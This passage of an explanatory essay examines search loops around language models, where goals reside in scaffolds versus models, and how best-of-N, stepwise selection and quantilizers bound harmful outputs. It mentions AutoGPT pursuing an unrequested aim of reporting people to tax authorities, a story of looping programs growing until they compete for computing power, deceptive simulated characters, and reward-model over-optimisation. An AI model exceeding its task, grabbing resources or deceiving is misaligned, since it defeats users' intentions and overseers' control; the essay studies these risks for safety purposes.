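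Search in text also lacks the exact list that a tree search program keeps of open branches and how each has performed. In a chain of thought, abandoned attempts stay in the context, where they can influence whatever follows, and nothing guarantees that the model will return to a promising branch. DeepSeek's researchers say that R1 sometimes gets trapped in a wrong line of reasoning. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) tested models on a task of discovering which elements combine. R1 came close to human performance and repeated known combinations less than ordinary models did, but it spent more attempts on new combinations that failed than humans or o1 did. This evidence comes from one task and one early reasoning model. "Search" seems a fair name for the behaviour, provided it doesn't suggest the thoroughness of a search program.

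### Letting the model decide when to branch

In a halfway design, code keeps the records and the model controls the search. Herr, Rocktäschel and Raileanu (2025) tested this in *LLM-First Search* on Sudoku and on Countdown, a harder relative of the Game of 24 with up to seven numbers and varying targets. At each position, the model rates the available moves, and the program makes the best-rated one and queues the rest by rating. Before the next move, the program asks the model whether to continue or switch. If the model switches, the program continues from the top entry in the queue.

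This replaces the exploration constant c of MCTS, which can affect performance considerably. In Herr and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, a combined measure of MCTS's win rate fell from 7.20 at c = 0.5 to 5.39 at c = 1. They report that, without tuning such a constant, their method outperformed MCTS, breadth-first tree-of-thoughts and best-first search on the harder tasks, and that it gained more from a stronger core model.

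These puzzles have short lists of legal moves, which the program supplied. The model took over deciding whether to branch but didn't have to keep track of the branches, a task that a chain of thought does unreliably.

### Loops around reasoning models

Combining learned reasoning with outer sampling works better than either alone. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024 with a single answer and 86.7% with a vote among 64 answers. At least one of the 64 was right on 90.0% of the problems, so a perfect verifier would have scored 3.3 points higher than the vote. Voting among 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score from 9.3% to only 13.4%.

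Hand-written procedures also came back in programming contests. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached gold-medal level on the 2025 IOI with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. Their procedure closely resembles o1-ioi's: generate many programs, group them by behaviour, rank the groups and submit in rotation. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) added GenCorrect, a loop that repeatedly generates and corrects programs. Its researchers used the loop on the 2025 and 2026 IOI with two models they had already trained with reinforcement learning for this kind of contest.

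OpenAI's result with o3 showed that a better model could beat an older model's elaborate loop. Loops are still useful, though, because a team can get better results from a fixed model by sampling several answers and selecting among them.

### What is left of the heuristic core

The description of a heuristic model inside a loop that does the searching fits GPT-4o's 711-token answers well. It fits o3 and R1 only at a smaller scale, in how they choose each token and in habits such as writing "wait" and starting again. When a loop is wrapped around one of these models, some of the search is in code that a programmer can read and change, and some is in behaviour the model learned in training.

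Training a model on the results of a search doesn't build the verifier into the model. Every solution used to train rStar-Math's core model reached the right answer and contained code that ran, yet the final model solved only 78.4% of MATH problems in one pass. Training makes a model more likely to produce the kind of output the verifier accepted, but the model can still produce wrong answers, which a loop with a sound verifier can reject. This is why a system such as AlphaProof keeps its proof checker running, however good its network becomes.

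Distillation passes the verifier's blind spots into the model's weights. Suppose that 20% of a model's leap-year functions are right, 60% treat every fourth year as a leap year and 20% are broken, and that the only test years are 2023 and 2024. Four ideal rounds of best-of-2 distillation would eliminate nearly all the broken functions, leaving about 25% right and 75% wrong for 1900. A programmer who finds this mistake in a loop can add 1900 to the tests and run the loop again. After distillation, the model makes the mistake without any loop, and correcting it takes more training.

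DeepSeek met two milder versions of this problem. The reward for R1-Zero covered only correct answers and formatting, and the model's reasoning drifted into a mixture of English and Chinese. The researchers added a reward for staying in one language to R1's training, even though this slightly reduced performance. They also used a reward model to score general helpfulness, which no program can check. When they trained on its scores for too long, the scores kept rising while the language model's programming results fell, so they limited those rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning.

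## Does the goal belong to the scaffold, the model or the whole system?

When a programmer adds 1900 to the leap-year tests, the loop starts to return correct functions although the model hasn't changed. That suggests the goal is in the scaffold, but there are also arguments for placing it in the model or in the whole system. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The answer affects whether a safety evaluator should examine the code, the model, or both running together.

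### The case for the scaffold

Suppose, as before, that 20% of the core model's leap-year functions follow the full rule, 60% treat every fourth year as a leap year and 20% are broken. A best-of-10 loop with tests for the full rule returns a correct function 89% of the time. If the programmer leaves the prompt alone but rewrites the tests for the older Julian calendar, in which every fourth year is a leap year, the loop returns an every-fourth-year function about 99.99% of the time (1 − 0.4¹⁰). The core model still writes the same mixture of functions. Since only the tests changed, it is natural to say that the goal is in the tests.

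The weakness of this argument is that changing almost any part of a system changes its results. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises this problem for Alex Flint's suggestion that "redirectability" could help to distinguish an agent from its environment. A programmer could also get Julian functions by asking for them in the prompt, or by training the network on old almanacs, without editing the tests.

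### The case for the model

The tests in the leap-year loop are a list of years and expected answers. The core model supplies everything else, including the connection between the words "leap year" and a rule about dividing by 4, 100 and 400. In an agent loop, it can also add aims. Dan Neidle says he asked AutoGPT only to find sellers of tax-avoidance schemes, but it also tried to report them to the tax authority. The scaffold was general-purpose code with no rule about tax, so the extra aim must have come from the core model's output.

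A stronger version of the argument is that the network already represents goals internally. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The model had to move through a maze to a goal square, one square at a time. A program gave it the whole grid as text, so it never had to explore or remember. The mazes came in five sizes, from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15, and six wall densities, with ten mazes for each combination and ten attempts at each maze. The loop around the model had no verifier and did not search.

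The model made fewer optimal moves as the mazes got larger and had more walls. Reflecting or rotating a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout. It also completed subgoals. In every run where a locked door blocked the way, it collected the key, opened the door and reached the goal.

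The model did less well when the key was useless. With the door removed, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, it collected the key 67.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the goal in the prompt competed with an association from training, since keys usually mean progress in games. If so, the network has goals from its training as well as the one in the prompt.

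Arghal and colleagues then trained probes, small classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's internal activations. Before the model began to reason, the best probe identified the contents of about 70% of squares. It placed the goal and the model's position less than two squares from their true locations on average, but often missed walls. Of the moves that were wrong for the real maze, 57.9% on average were optimal for the maze the probe decoded, so some apparent failures to pursue the goal may have come from an inaccurate internal representation of the maze.

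That figure needs some caution because two of the four possible moves are often optimal in open space, so a random move would match fairly often. The real maze predicted the model's moves at least as well as the decoded one in nearly every condition. In 7 × 7 mazes, for example, 97.3% of moves were optimal for the real maze and 90.1% for the decoded one.

Another probe tried to predict the model's next ten moves from one set of activations. It got the next move right 66.5% of the time after the model had reasoned, compared with 41.5% before reasoning and 25% for guessing. Activations from before the reasoning predicted longer sequences better, but the probe got the first five moves right only 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing.

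These results show that the activations contain information about the goal's location and the upcoming moves, but not that this information steers the model. Arghal and colleagues tried to test that by overwriting activations with those from a maze in which the goal or the model's position had moved. Changing one layer at a time had no effect. The model's choices changed only when they overwrote every layer at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the move. They leave the causal question open. The goal also came from the prompt, so the experiment supports the claim that a model can represent a goal someone gives it, which is weaker than the claim that it has goals when nobody gives it one.

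### The case for the whole system

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, has argued that the ability to solve long tasks goes together with wanting, in the behaviourist sense that a system keeps steering towards an outcome when obstacles appear. A search loop suggests how this could be true of a whole system but not of the network inside it. Someone who studies only the text that goes into and comes out of the core model may find nothing that looks like wanting. But when a scaffold keeps asking the core model to advance a task, the two together may keep removing obstacles until the task is done. Harder tasks give developers a reason to let the combined system handle more of the obstacles, so it could become a powerful optimiser even if nobody trained a network to have goals about the world.

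*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* makes a related argument through a story. Its author imagines a very capable text predictor without memory, wants or plans, which can manage only about ten seconds' worth of human thought at a time. A user asks it for a better way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow. It replies with a short program that

1. queries the model for a list of ideas;
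2. queries it again, separately, for code to carry out each idea;
3. runs the code.

The user reads this program and decides not to run it. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* then describes what might have happened if the user had run it. The program might have crashed, or placed many orders for paperclips. Or one of the calls might have produced code that let the separate, poorly coordinated attempts share information. Later calls could have improved that code until a large collection of programs was competing for computing power, with the best-organised branch shutting down the rest.

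No single model call in this story needs a long-term plan. The model proposes the program because it is a good answer to the user's question, and the programs supply the memory and repetition that the model lacks. The part that acts as the agent "doesn't have to be the smart piece of the system", because it only has to keep calling the model. This is almost as good a reason to assign the goal to the scaffold as to the whole system. But here the model also wrote the scaffold, and the goal came from the user's question. The story shows that this combination of model and programs is conceivable, and the author says it was meant to describe a concrete way a limited model could become dangerous. It gives no evidence about how often such code would run for long without failing.

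The whole-system view has a practical version. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that inferring an agent's behaviour from the bare model's answers to questions relies on a strong and unsubstantiated assumption, because the two settings differ in inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing. For example, a model may answer a short question by saying it would never delete a user's files, but inside a coding agent it receives thousands of lines of logs and a tool that deletes files.

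The difficulty with the whole-system view is deciding where the system ends. The leap-year loop includes tests that a programmer wrote and could rewrite, so someone might reasonably count the programmer as part of the system too.

### Testing what adapts

Kenton and colleagues offer a formal way to decide. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if its actions had different effects on the world. A rock that happens to fit a pipe reduces the flow of water, but it isn't an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

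Their main example is a mouse choosing between two squares, one of which contains cheese. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other. Choosing right gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and choosing left gets it 30% of the time. A mouse that is trying to get cheese will switch to the left if an experimenter starts putting the cheese there most of the time and the mouse has enough trials to learn this. It will also switch if the experimenter makes the ice so slippery that it usually ends up on the opposite side.

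The experimenter cuts causal links to find out what the mouse values for its own sake. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so it valued position only as a means. The cheese has no further effects in this model to cut. The mouse therefore keeps responding to changes in the cheese's location, as long as its choice still affects whether it gets any, so the cheese counts as something it values for its own sake.

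The same procedure works on the best-of-10 loop, with the user's calendar program as the world. At the start, both the tests and the calendar follow the full modern rule.

1. **Change what the tests reward.** The programmer switches the tests to the Julian rule. The core model writes the same mixture of functions, but the loop now returns an every-fourth-year function. The selection step has adapted and the core model hasn't.
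2. **Cut the link between the answer and the user.** The user now throws every answer away. The loop still returns whatever scores highest and still responds to changes in the tests. The score is therefore the loop's final objective, in the way that cheese is the mouse's.
3. **Change which functions work in the world.** The user's calendar becomes Julian, but the tests stay as they were. Nothing adapts. The loop continues to return functions that follow the modern rule, which are now wrong for the user.
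4. **Connect the tests to the world.** The programmer makes the tests run each candidate inside the user's calendar program. When the calendar becomes Julian, the scores change and so does the returned function. The loop now adapts to the world without help, although the core model still writes the same mixture.
5. **Tell the core model.** The prompt now mentions that the calendar is Julian. A competent model will write mostly every-fourth-year functions, even without a loop.

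The selection step meets the criterion in steps 1 and 2 only if the tests count as part of its environment. If they count as part of the decision-maker, rewriting them is like replacing the mouse's brain, and nothing in the original system has adapted. Kenton and colleagues accept that the classification depends on which variables the analyst includes, and say that a decision or an objective exists only relative to that choice.

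Step 5 complicates the view that the core model has no goal. Kenton and colleagues say that a policy learned by reinforcement learning generally isn't an agent after training, because it is frozen, although the training process is an agent. By that standard, a core model with fixed weights isn't an agent. But they count humans as agents partly because people change their behaviour when told that its consequences have changed, and a language model can do this too. Whether the core model is an agent depends on whether describing the change in the prompt counts as making the model aware of it or as giving a fixed rule one more input.

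In step 3, the loop resembles a thermostat connected to a heater that someone has converted into a cooler. Kenton and colleagues don't call the thermostat an agent, because it doesn't adapt to the change. The thermostat together with its design process counts as one, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the conversion. Similarly, a leap-year loop and a programmer who listens to complaints adapt to the user's calendar, even if the loop alone does not. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

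Kenton and colleagues' nearest example to a generator with a verifier is an actor–critic system in reinforcement learning. The critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses the action with the best estimate. A detailed model treats them as two agents, with the actor pursuing a high estimate from the critic and the critic pursuing accuracy. A coarser model that leaves out the estimates treats them as a single agent pursuing reward. Both models are correct. They reject a model that has a critic but no actor, because it implies that the system isn't trying to influence the reward, when in any practical sense it is. An analyst who studies a verifier separately from the rest of the loop could make the same mistake.

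The analogy to actor-critic learning isn't exact, because the actor learns from the critic, while the core model in a best-of-N loop learns nothing from the scores. The selection step fills the actor's role by using the scores to choose an output.

### Testing what a goal predicts

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give a measure with degrees instead of a yes or no. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. The measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), takes four steps:

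1. Choose which variables are the decisions and which goal to test.
2. For each level of success at that goal, find the most random behaviour that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the system beyond the goal and its competence.
3. Find which of these behaviours best predicts what the system actually does.
4. Subtract the accuracy of a prediction that treats every option as equally likely.

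For one decision among k options, the result is

MEG = max over m of E[log m(d | s) − log(1/k)]

where d is the decision, s is what the system observes before deciding, m is one of the behaviours from step 2, and the average E is over the system's real behaviour. Suppose a mouse sees which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction has an average log probability of −0.50, and a coin flip has −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, and a mouse that moved at random would score 0.

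The measure can compare the leap-year model with and without its loop. If the decision has only two options, a function that passes the tests and one that fails, the best-of-10 loop passes 89% of the time and scores 0.35. The core model alone passes 20% of the time and scores 0.19, the same as the mouse, because the measure scores reliably missing a target as highly as reliably hitting it. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest making the score negative for systems that do worse than chance.

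But the core model writes programs rather than choosing between "pass" and "fail". Suppose it chooses among a million possible programs, of which ten pass. The core model then scores 1.8, the loop 9.9 and a system that always passes 11.5. The loop is more goal-directed than the core model in both versions, but the core model's score, which was an artefact of its failures in the first version, is now good evidence of skill. A random writer would pass once in 100,000 tries, so a model that passes one time in five does far better than chance even before any selection.

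MacDermott and colleagues list this dependence on the choice of variables as a limitation. Any system that behaves deterministically is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so they say it would be uninformative to measure a language model against the text it produces. A system may also look aimless because nobody measured the variable it was pursuing. Their measure uses only behaviour in the situations observed, so it can't distinguish a loop that pursues working functions from one that pursues passing tests if the functions that work are exactly those that pass. They suggest that Kenton and colleagues' method of changing the system's circumstances might help to separate such goals.

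### Whether the answer depends on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard think a better formula can't fix these problems. In one of their variations on the mouse example, there is no cheese. In another, a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, so random and optimal behaviour look the same. These cases are weak objections to MEG, which gives a score of zero when decisions can't affect the goal, as Rajcic and Søgaard partly concede in a footnote.

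Their objection about granularity is more serious. A mouse that runs to the cheese might be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, something yellow or relief from hunger. Similarly, the goal of a leap-year loop might be to pass four particular tests, write a correct function or please the user. All of these goals fit the same behaviour until someone finds a case that separates them, and there is always another distinction to draw.

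They also object to searching for goals inside a network. Different networks can pursue the same goal in different ways, and part of a goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse may find cheese because it has learned to look for yellow things. To support this objection, they trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about large language models. Arghal and colleagues worked on a different problem, reading activations during a task, and recovered a good deal of information about the goal.

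A further objection concerns systems that respond to one another. If two mice compete for the cheese, each mouse's best move depends on its prediction of the other's, and the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The same problem could arise in a scaffold that runs many agents at once. Rajcic and Søgaard recommend studying interacting systems in realistic simulations and recording features such as persistence without first assigning a goal.

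They conclude that measuring goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system. This is right about the word "goal", but some claims about a loop can still be tested. Once an analyst has said which tests will change and which parts will stay fixed, anyone can run the loop and see whether its answers change. Two observers may disagree about whether the tests belong to the agent or its environment and still agree about every result in the five steps above. For most safety purposes, the results matter more than the label because they identify which edit would redirect the system.

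### Wrapper-minds and messy goals

The blogger nostalgebraist coined the term "wrapper-mind" for an AI whose outermost loop directs all its other abilities towards one fixed goal. The wrapper decides which ability to use and when, and nothing inside it can revise the goal. Nostalgebraist argued that writers on AI risk often assume advanced systems will have this structure without giving a good reason, and that people don't have it, because they reconsider their goals as they learn.

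In a clean system, as Carlsmith's *“Clean” vs. “messy” goal-directedness* describes it, a "goal slot" is separate from the machinery that pursues the goal, so someone could change the goal and leave the machinery as it was. A best-of-N loop has this structure by construction, at least in outline. In a messy system, goal-directed behaviour comes from a tangle of local heuristics and impulses, in which goals, beliefs and skills are hard to separate. Carlsmith regards the distinction as a spectrum and puts humans somewhere in the middle. Pressure to adapt to many environments favours explicit reasoning about goals, while pressure to act quickly in a familiar environment favours heuristics. In his example, a bond trader with good instincts will often beat one who reasons through each trade, but would do badly trading cryptocurrency.

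A scaffold around a heuristic core combines a clean goal slot, the verifier, with a messy network. The verifier controls less than a goal slot would in a true wrapper-mind, however, because it can choose only among candidates that the core model writes. If GPT-OSS-20B's attraction to keys added a detour to every candidate route, a verifier that rewarded short routes would have no direct route to choose.

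Carlsmith gives a human example of why goals and abilities may not be fully separable. Bob cares deeply about animals and takes a job on a factory farm to earn money for animal charities. Fred has the same general abilities but loves the work. Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob's compassion interferes. A core model could be in Bob's position when the verifier rewards something the model's training discouraged. The loop would then be worse at that goal than its success at other tasks would suggest, and swapping the verifier would not redirect the loop's full ability to the new goal.

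Carlsmith's argument is about what training might produce inside a network, and he says he is unsure how to draw the distinction. In a scaffold, the separation is at least visible in the code, although reasoning models blur it by doing some of the search themselves.

### Content, persistence and means

Much of the disagreement comes from treating a goal as one thing. It is possible to ask separately what outcome a system is directed at, what keeps it going after a failure, and what determines how it tries to get there. The answers differ between loops:

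| Loop | Content of the goal | Persistence | Choice of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N with tests | The prompt shapes the candidates and the tests choose among them | A counter in the scaffold | The core model, within each answer |
| Tree search | The prompt and whatever scores the nodes | The scaffold's record of branches and their scores | The core model proposes steps and the scaffold chooses which to extend |
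| Agent loop | The user's instruction as the core model interprets it, plus any checks | The scaffold's repeated calls and stored text, and the core model's decisions to continue or stop | Mostly the core model, using the tools available |

The goal's content is easiest to locate when the verifier is a separate program. In AlphaProof, the formal statement fixes what counts as success, and the network's errors can't change it. In tree-of-thoughts, GPT-4 rated its own steps, so misjudgements such as its rejection of the word "agend" became part of the search's goal, and there was no separate set of tests for a programmer to correct.

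The strongest reason to attribute the goal to the scaffold is that it provides persistence. In a best-of-N loop, this persistence is only an instruction to sample N times, and the core model has no record of earlier failures. Monte Carlo tree search is more persistent because its statistics let it return to a branch it left many rounds earlier. When a reasoning model checks its work and starts again within one answer, the model provides some of this persistence itself.

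In an agent loop, persistence also depends on what the scaffold puts into each prompt. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) models this formally. A scaffold's state includes the text currently in the model's context, the contents of its memory store and whatever it has just retrieved from that store. A fact about the agent's identity is active only if it is present in a form that can influence the model's next output, so storing it isn't enough. The same reasoning applies to goals. If a user says at the start "never email customers" and the scaffold later trims that instruction from the prompt to save space, the instruction may still be on disk, but it won't affect the next call.

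A better memory system would help with this, but *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* (2025) argues that scaffolding can reduce the instability of such agents and cannot eliminate it. Memory modules and tools still depend on the model reading and writing text, so a change in the scaffold's assumptions can expose the model's unpredictable behaviour. The paper conjectures that making an agent more stable also makes it less versatile. It bases this on an analogy with known results in statistics and gives no proof.

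In all three loops, the core model mostly decides how to pursue the goal, and it has the most freedom in an agent loop. A best-of-N verifier can reject a bad method if the method is visible in the finished answer. In Neidle's case, a test of the seller list's accuracy would have passed whether or not the agent had tried to report the sellers.

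## How far can selection push the output from what the model would normally say?

In a best-of-N loop the core model writes every candidate, so the loop can return a bizarre answer that the verifier strongly favours only if one of the N samples contains it. This puts an upper limit on the chance of a harmful answer, whatever the verifier rewards. The limit is far higher for searches that select at every step, and it is hard to calculate for loops that feed earlier attempts back into the prompt.

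### The bound for best-of-N

Suppose that, for one fixed prompt, a single sample from the core model is harmful with probability ε. The coverage formula for right answers then gives the chance that at least one of N samples is harmful, and if none is, the loop has nothing harmful to return. So

P(harmful answer) ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^N ≤ Nε

The last step holds because the chance of at least one harmful sample can't exceed the sum of the N separate chances. If ε is one in a million and N is 1,000, the middle expression gives 0.09995% and Nε gives 0.1%. The loop then returns a harmful answer at most about once in a thousand runs, compared with once in a million for the model alone.

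How far selection shifts the output depends on the verifier. Suppose that one in a million of the leap-year functions a model writes also deletes the user's files, and that all of these file-deleting functions get the dates right. The tests check only dates, and 20% of all functions pass, so five in a million of the passing functions delete files. A best-of-10 loop finds a passing function 89% of the time, so it returns a file-deleting one in about 4.5 of every million runs. That rate could rise to at most ten in a million, if the verifier favored file deletion. A verifier that rejected file deletion would bring it close to zero.

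The same cap applies to each answer separately. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) give an exact formula for the probability that best-of-N returns an answer y, assuming no two answers have the same score:

π_N(y) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N

Here F(y) is the share of the model's samples that score no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the share that score strictly lower. The two shares differ by π_ref(y), the probability that the model gives y in a single sample. Raising two numbers between 0 and 1 to the Nth power multiplies the gap between them by at most N, so selection can make an answer at most N times as likely as it is in a single sample.

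Beirami and colleagues also prove that, as scored by the verifier, a best-of-N answer beats a single fresh sample at most N/(N + 1) of the time. That is 91% for ten samples and 99.9% for 1,000. Going from ten samples to 1,000 adds at most nine percentage points to the win rate, while the upper limit on harm rises a hundredfold. But the win rate understates the value of extra samples when the goal is to find one rare correct proof.

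The bound covers a single run, so harmful outputs can still add up over many queries. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out that if ε is one in a million, a model that answers a million queries a day produces about one harmful output a day. A best-of-1,000 loop with the worst possible verifier could raise that to about 1,000 a day.

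A loop that keeps trying until an answer passes has no fixed N. If a share w of the model's answers pass, the loop makes each passing answer exactly 1/w times as likely. That factor is only five for the leap-year tests, but it is 100,000 for a problem that the model solves once in 100,000 tries. In that case, a harmful answer that passes and that the model gives once in a million tries would make up 10% of what the loop returns. Limiting the number of tries therefore limits risk as well as compute.

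### Measuring the distance with KL divergence

Researchers often summarise how far selection has moved a model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new distribution π and the original π_ref. For each output, they take the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and then the logarithm of that ratio. They average the result over the outputs that the new system produces:

D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E_{y∼π} [log (π(y) / π_ref(y))]

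A divergence of zero means that the new system produces each output with the same probability as the original model. With natural logarithms, divergence is measured in nats, and a divergence of one nat means that a typical output of the new system is about 2.7 times as likely as it was under the original model.

Beirami and colleagues show that log N − (N − 1)/N is only an upper bound on the divergence of best-of-N, though many papers took it to be the exact value. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which has the higher reward. Best-of-N returns that output with probability 1 − 1/2^N. This can at most double from 50% to 100%, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.4 nats for N = 10 and 3.6 for N = 100, and keeps growing with N. It is nearly exact when the model has so many possible outputs that it rarely gives the same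 one twice. On the question "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already well off at about 20 samples.

For safety purposes, a limit on KL divergence is much weaker than a limit on how many times more likely any output can become. Best-of-100 moves a model by at most 3.6 nats and makes any output at most 100 times more likely, so it could return a one-in-a-million harmful output at most 0.01% of the time. A system that gave that output 30% of the time and otherwise behaved like the original model would be only 3.5 nats away from the original, because KL divergence is an average and a huge change in a few outputs adds little to it.

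Reinforcement learning with a penalty on KL divergence has no such cap. Its ideal solution multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If an answer's reward is 14β above the rest, its odds against them increase by a factor of about 1.2 million.

### Selecting at every step

A simple step-by-step search samples ten possible first steps, keeps the one with the highest score, samples ten possible second steps from there, and continues for ten steps. It draws 100 samples, like best-of-100, but each is a single step, so it generates about a tenth as much text. Each selection can make a continuation up to ten times as likely as it would be under normal sampling, and these factors multiply, so ten selections can make a full output up to 10^10 times as likely.

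| | Best-of-100 | Best of 10 at each of 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | 100 whole answers | 100 single steps |
| Largest increase in one answer's probability | 100 times | 10¹⁰ times |
| Upper bound on KL divergence | 3.6 nats | 14.0 nats |
| Ceiling on harm if ε is one in a million | 0.01% | none |

The 14.0 comes from a theorem by Beirami and colleagues, which multiplies the bound for one selection (log 10 − 0.9, or about 1.4 nats) by the number of selections. The last entry is "none" because 10¹⁰ times one in a million is far above 100%. A ceiling of 0.1% would require ε to be below one in ten trillion.

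If a harmful plan has ten steps and the model would choose each one time in ten, every step is ordinary for the model, but it writes the whole plan only once in ten billion tries. Best-of-100 returns the plan at most once in 100 million tries. A step-by-step search that samples ten candidates per step, with a scorer that favours the plan, finds each step 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and completes the plan 1.4% of the time.

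This is a worst case, since the scorer has to favour the plan's steps before the plan is complete. But the multiplication also explains why step-by-step selection is efficient. Beirami and colleagues note that it generally reaches a similar trade-off between reward and divergence with an N one-tenth as large. The same multiplication makes rare good answers easier to find and weakens the guarantee against rare bad ones.

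### Feeding attempts back into the prompt

All of these bounds assume that the loop draws its samples from a known distribution. When a loop adds an error message or a failed draft to the prompt, the distribution changes, and so does ε. The bound becomes

P(harmful answer) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_N

where ε_i is the average chance that the attempt in round i is harmful, given the prompts that the loop has built up by then. If every term is one in a million, ten rounds give a ceiling of ten in a million. If one round's prompt raises its term to one in a thousand, the ceiling is 0.1% however safe the other rounds are. Nobody can measure the later terms from the first prompt alone, because the text they depend on doesn't exist yet.

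Small changes in a request's wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 rewrite each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways without trying to trick the target model. They estimated the chance of a harmful reply to each version. For one question about how to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B was about one in eight million. The estimate rose to 28% for the rewrite that scored highest, which asked for the "leading method to encourage xenophobic stances".

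These results show that an ε measured on one prompt can be useless for a slightly different one. They come from the worst of 25 rewrites of requests that were already harmful, so they don't show the effect of adding a failed unit test to a coding prompt. In an agent loop, the added text may also include web pages or emails whose authors want a harmful result.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed using the cap on purpose. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of a program that has to win money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. A maximiser picks the plan with the highest expected profit, even if no human trader would ever try it. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, works as follows:

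1. Start from a base distribution of actions that people consider normal, such as the plans that human traders make.
2. Rank the actions by the stated goal, here profit.
3. Choose at random, in proportion to the base distribution, from the top fraction q.

With q = 0.01, the quantilizer picks a random plan from the best 1%, so no plan becomes more than 100 times (1/q) as likely as it was among human traders. If the traders' plans cause an average of $1,000 in damage that the profit figure leaves out, the quantilizer's plans cause at most $100,000 on average, while a maximiser has no such limit.

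*When to use quantilization*, an essay on the theory, restates Taylor's proof that no strategy has a better worst-case guarantee than the quantilizer. If a strategy made some plan more than 100 times as likely, and all the hidden damage lay in that plan, the average damage would exceed $100,000. Among strategies that stay within the cap, the quantilizer also scores highest on the stated goal, because it gives the best plans as much probability as the cap allows and gives the rest none.

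Best-of-N sampling, like a quantilizer with a cap of N, makes no answer more than N times as likely as it would be under the model. With a cap of ten, the quantilizer's answer beats a fresh sample 95% of the time, while the best-of-10 answer does so at most 91% of the time. Beirami and colleagues find the opposite ranking when they compare the methods at equal KL divergence from the model. Both rankings are correct, but the first applies when the concern is the worst case and the second when it is average drift. Beirami and colleagues call the quantilizer's procedure "rewind-and-repeat" because a program can carry it out by sampling until an answer clears a threshold.

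The best q depends on how much hidden harm the base distribution contains. Suppose that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and that base actions do an average of 0.5 points of hidden harm. The guaranteed result is then

100 × (1 − q/2) − 0.5/q

Imitation (q = 1) guarantees 49.5 points. The best choice, q = 0.1, guarantees 90. Lowering q further to 0.001 drops the guarantee to −400, because the average score rises only from 95 to 99.95 while the possible harm becomes a hundred times as large.

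### Do power and danger rise together?

The essay *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that quantilizers built from language models offer little advantage over the models themselves. A program could prompt a model to describe how a good person would do a task, sample many descriptions and return the best. With one sample, the system is no more powerful than a random good person. With many, it can return plans that few good people would think of, which makes it more useful but also moves it away from the behaviour that seemed safe. The essay raises the concern that some of these rare samples will come from a simulated character that only pretends to be good, such as a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist.

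Picking the best of 1,000 samples narrows the choice by a factor of 1,000, or about ten bits, and takes 1,000 times the computation of generating one. The essay suggests that the money would probably be better spent on a larger model trained for longer.

One commenter on the essay accepts most of this, but says quantilizers are only meant to be safer than systems that don't imitate anything, and only on tasks that need little filtering of a base distribution that is actually safe. The commenter thinks the statistical trade-off matters fairly little compared with the danger that the training data are unsafe from the start, and suggests avoiding the extra computation by training a student model on the filtered outputs, much as BOND does with best-of-N. The cap carries over to the student only if training reproduces the target distribution faithfully, and running the student in another selection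 loop multiplies the cap again.

Whether selection makes a model more dangerous as it makes it more useful depends on how often the model already produces useful and harmful outputs. If a useful answer turns up once in a thousand samples and a harmful one once in a billion, best-of-1,000 with a good verifier finds the useful answer 63% of the time, while the chance of a harmful output is at most one in a million. If both turn up once in a million samples, the loop raises the chance of each by up to the same factor, and the objection holds. Quantilizing therefore suits tasks the model can already do occasionally, and helps little when useful outputs are as rare as harmful ones.

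### What the guarantees assume

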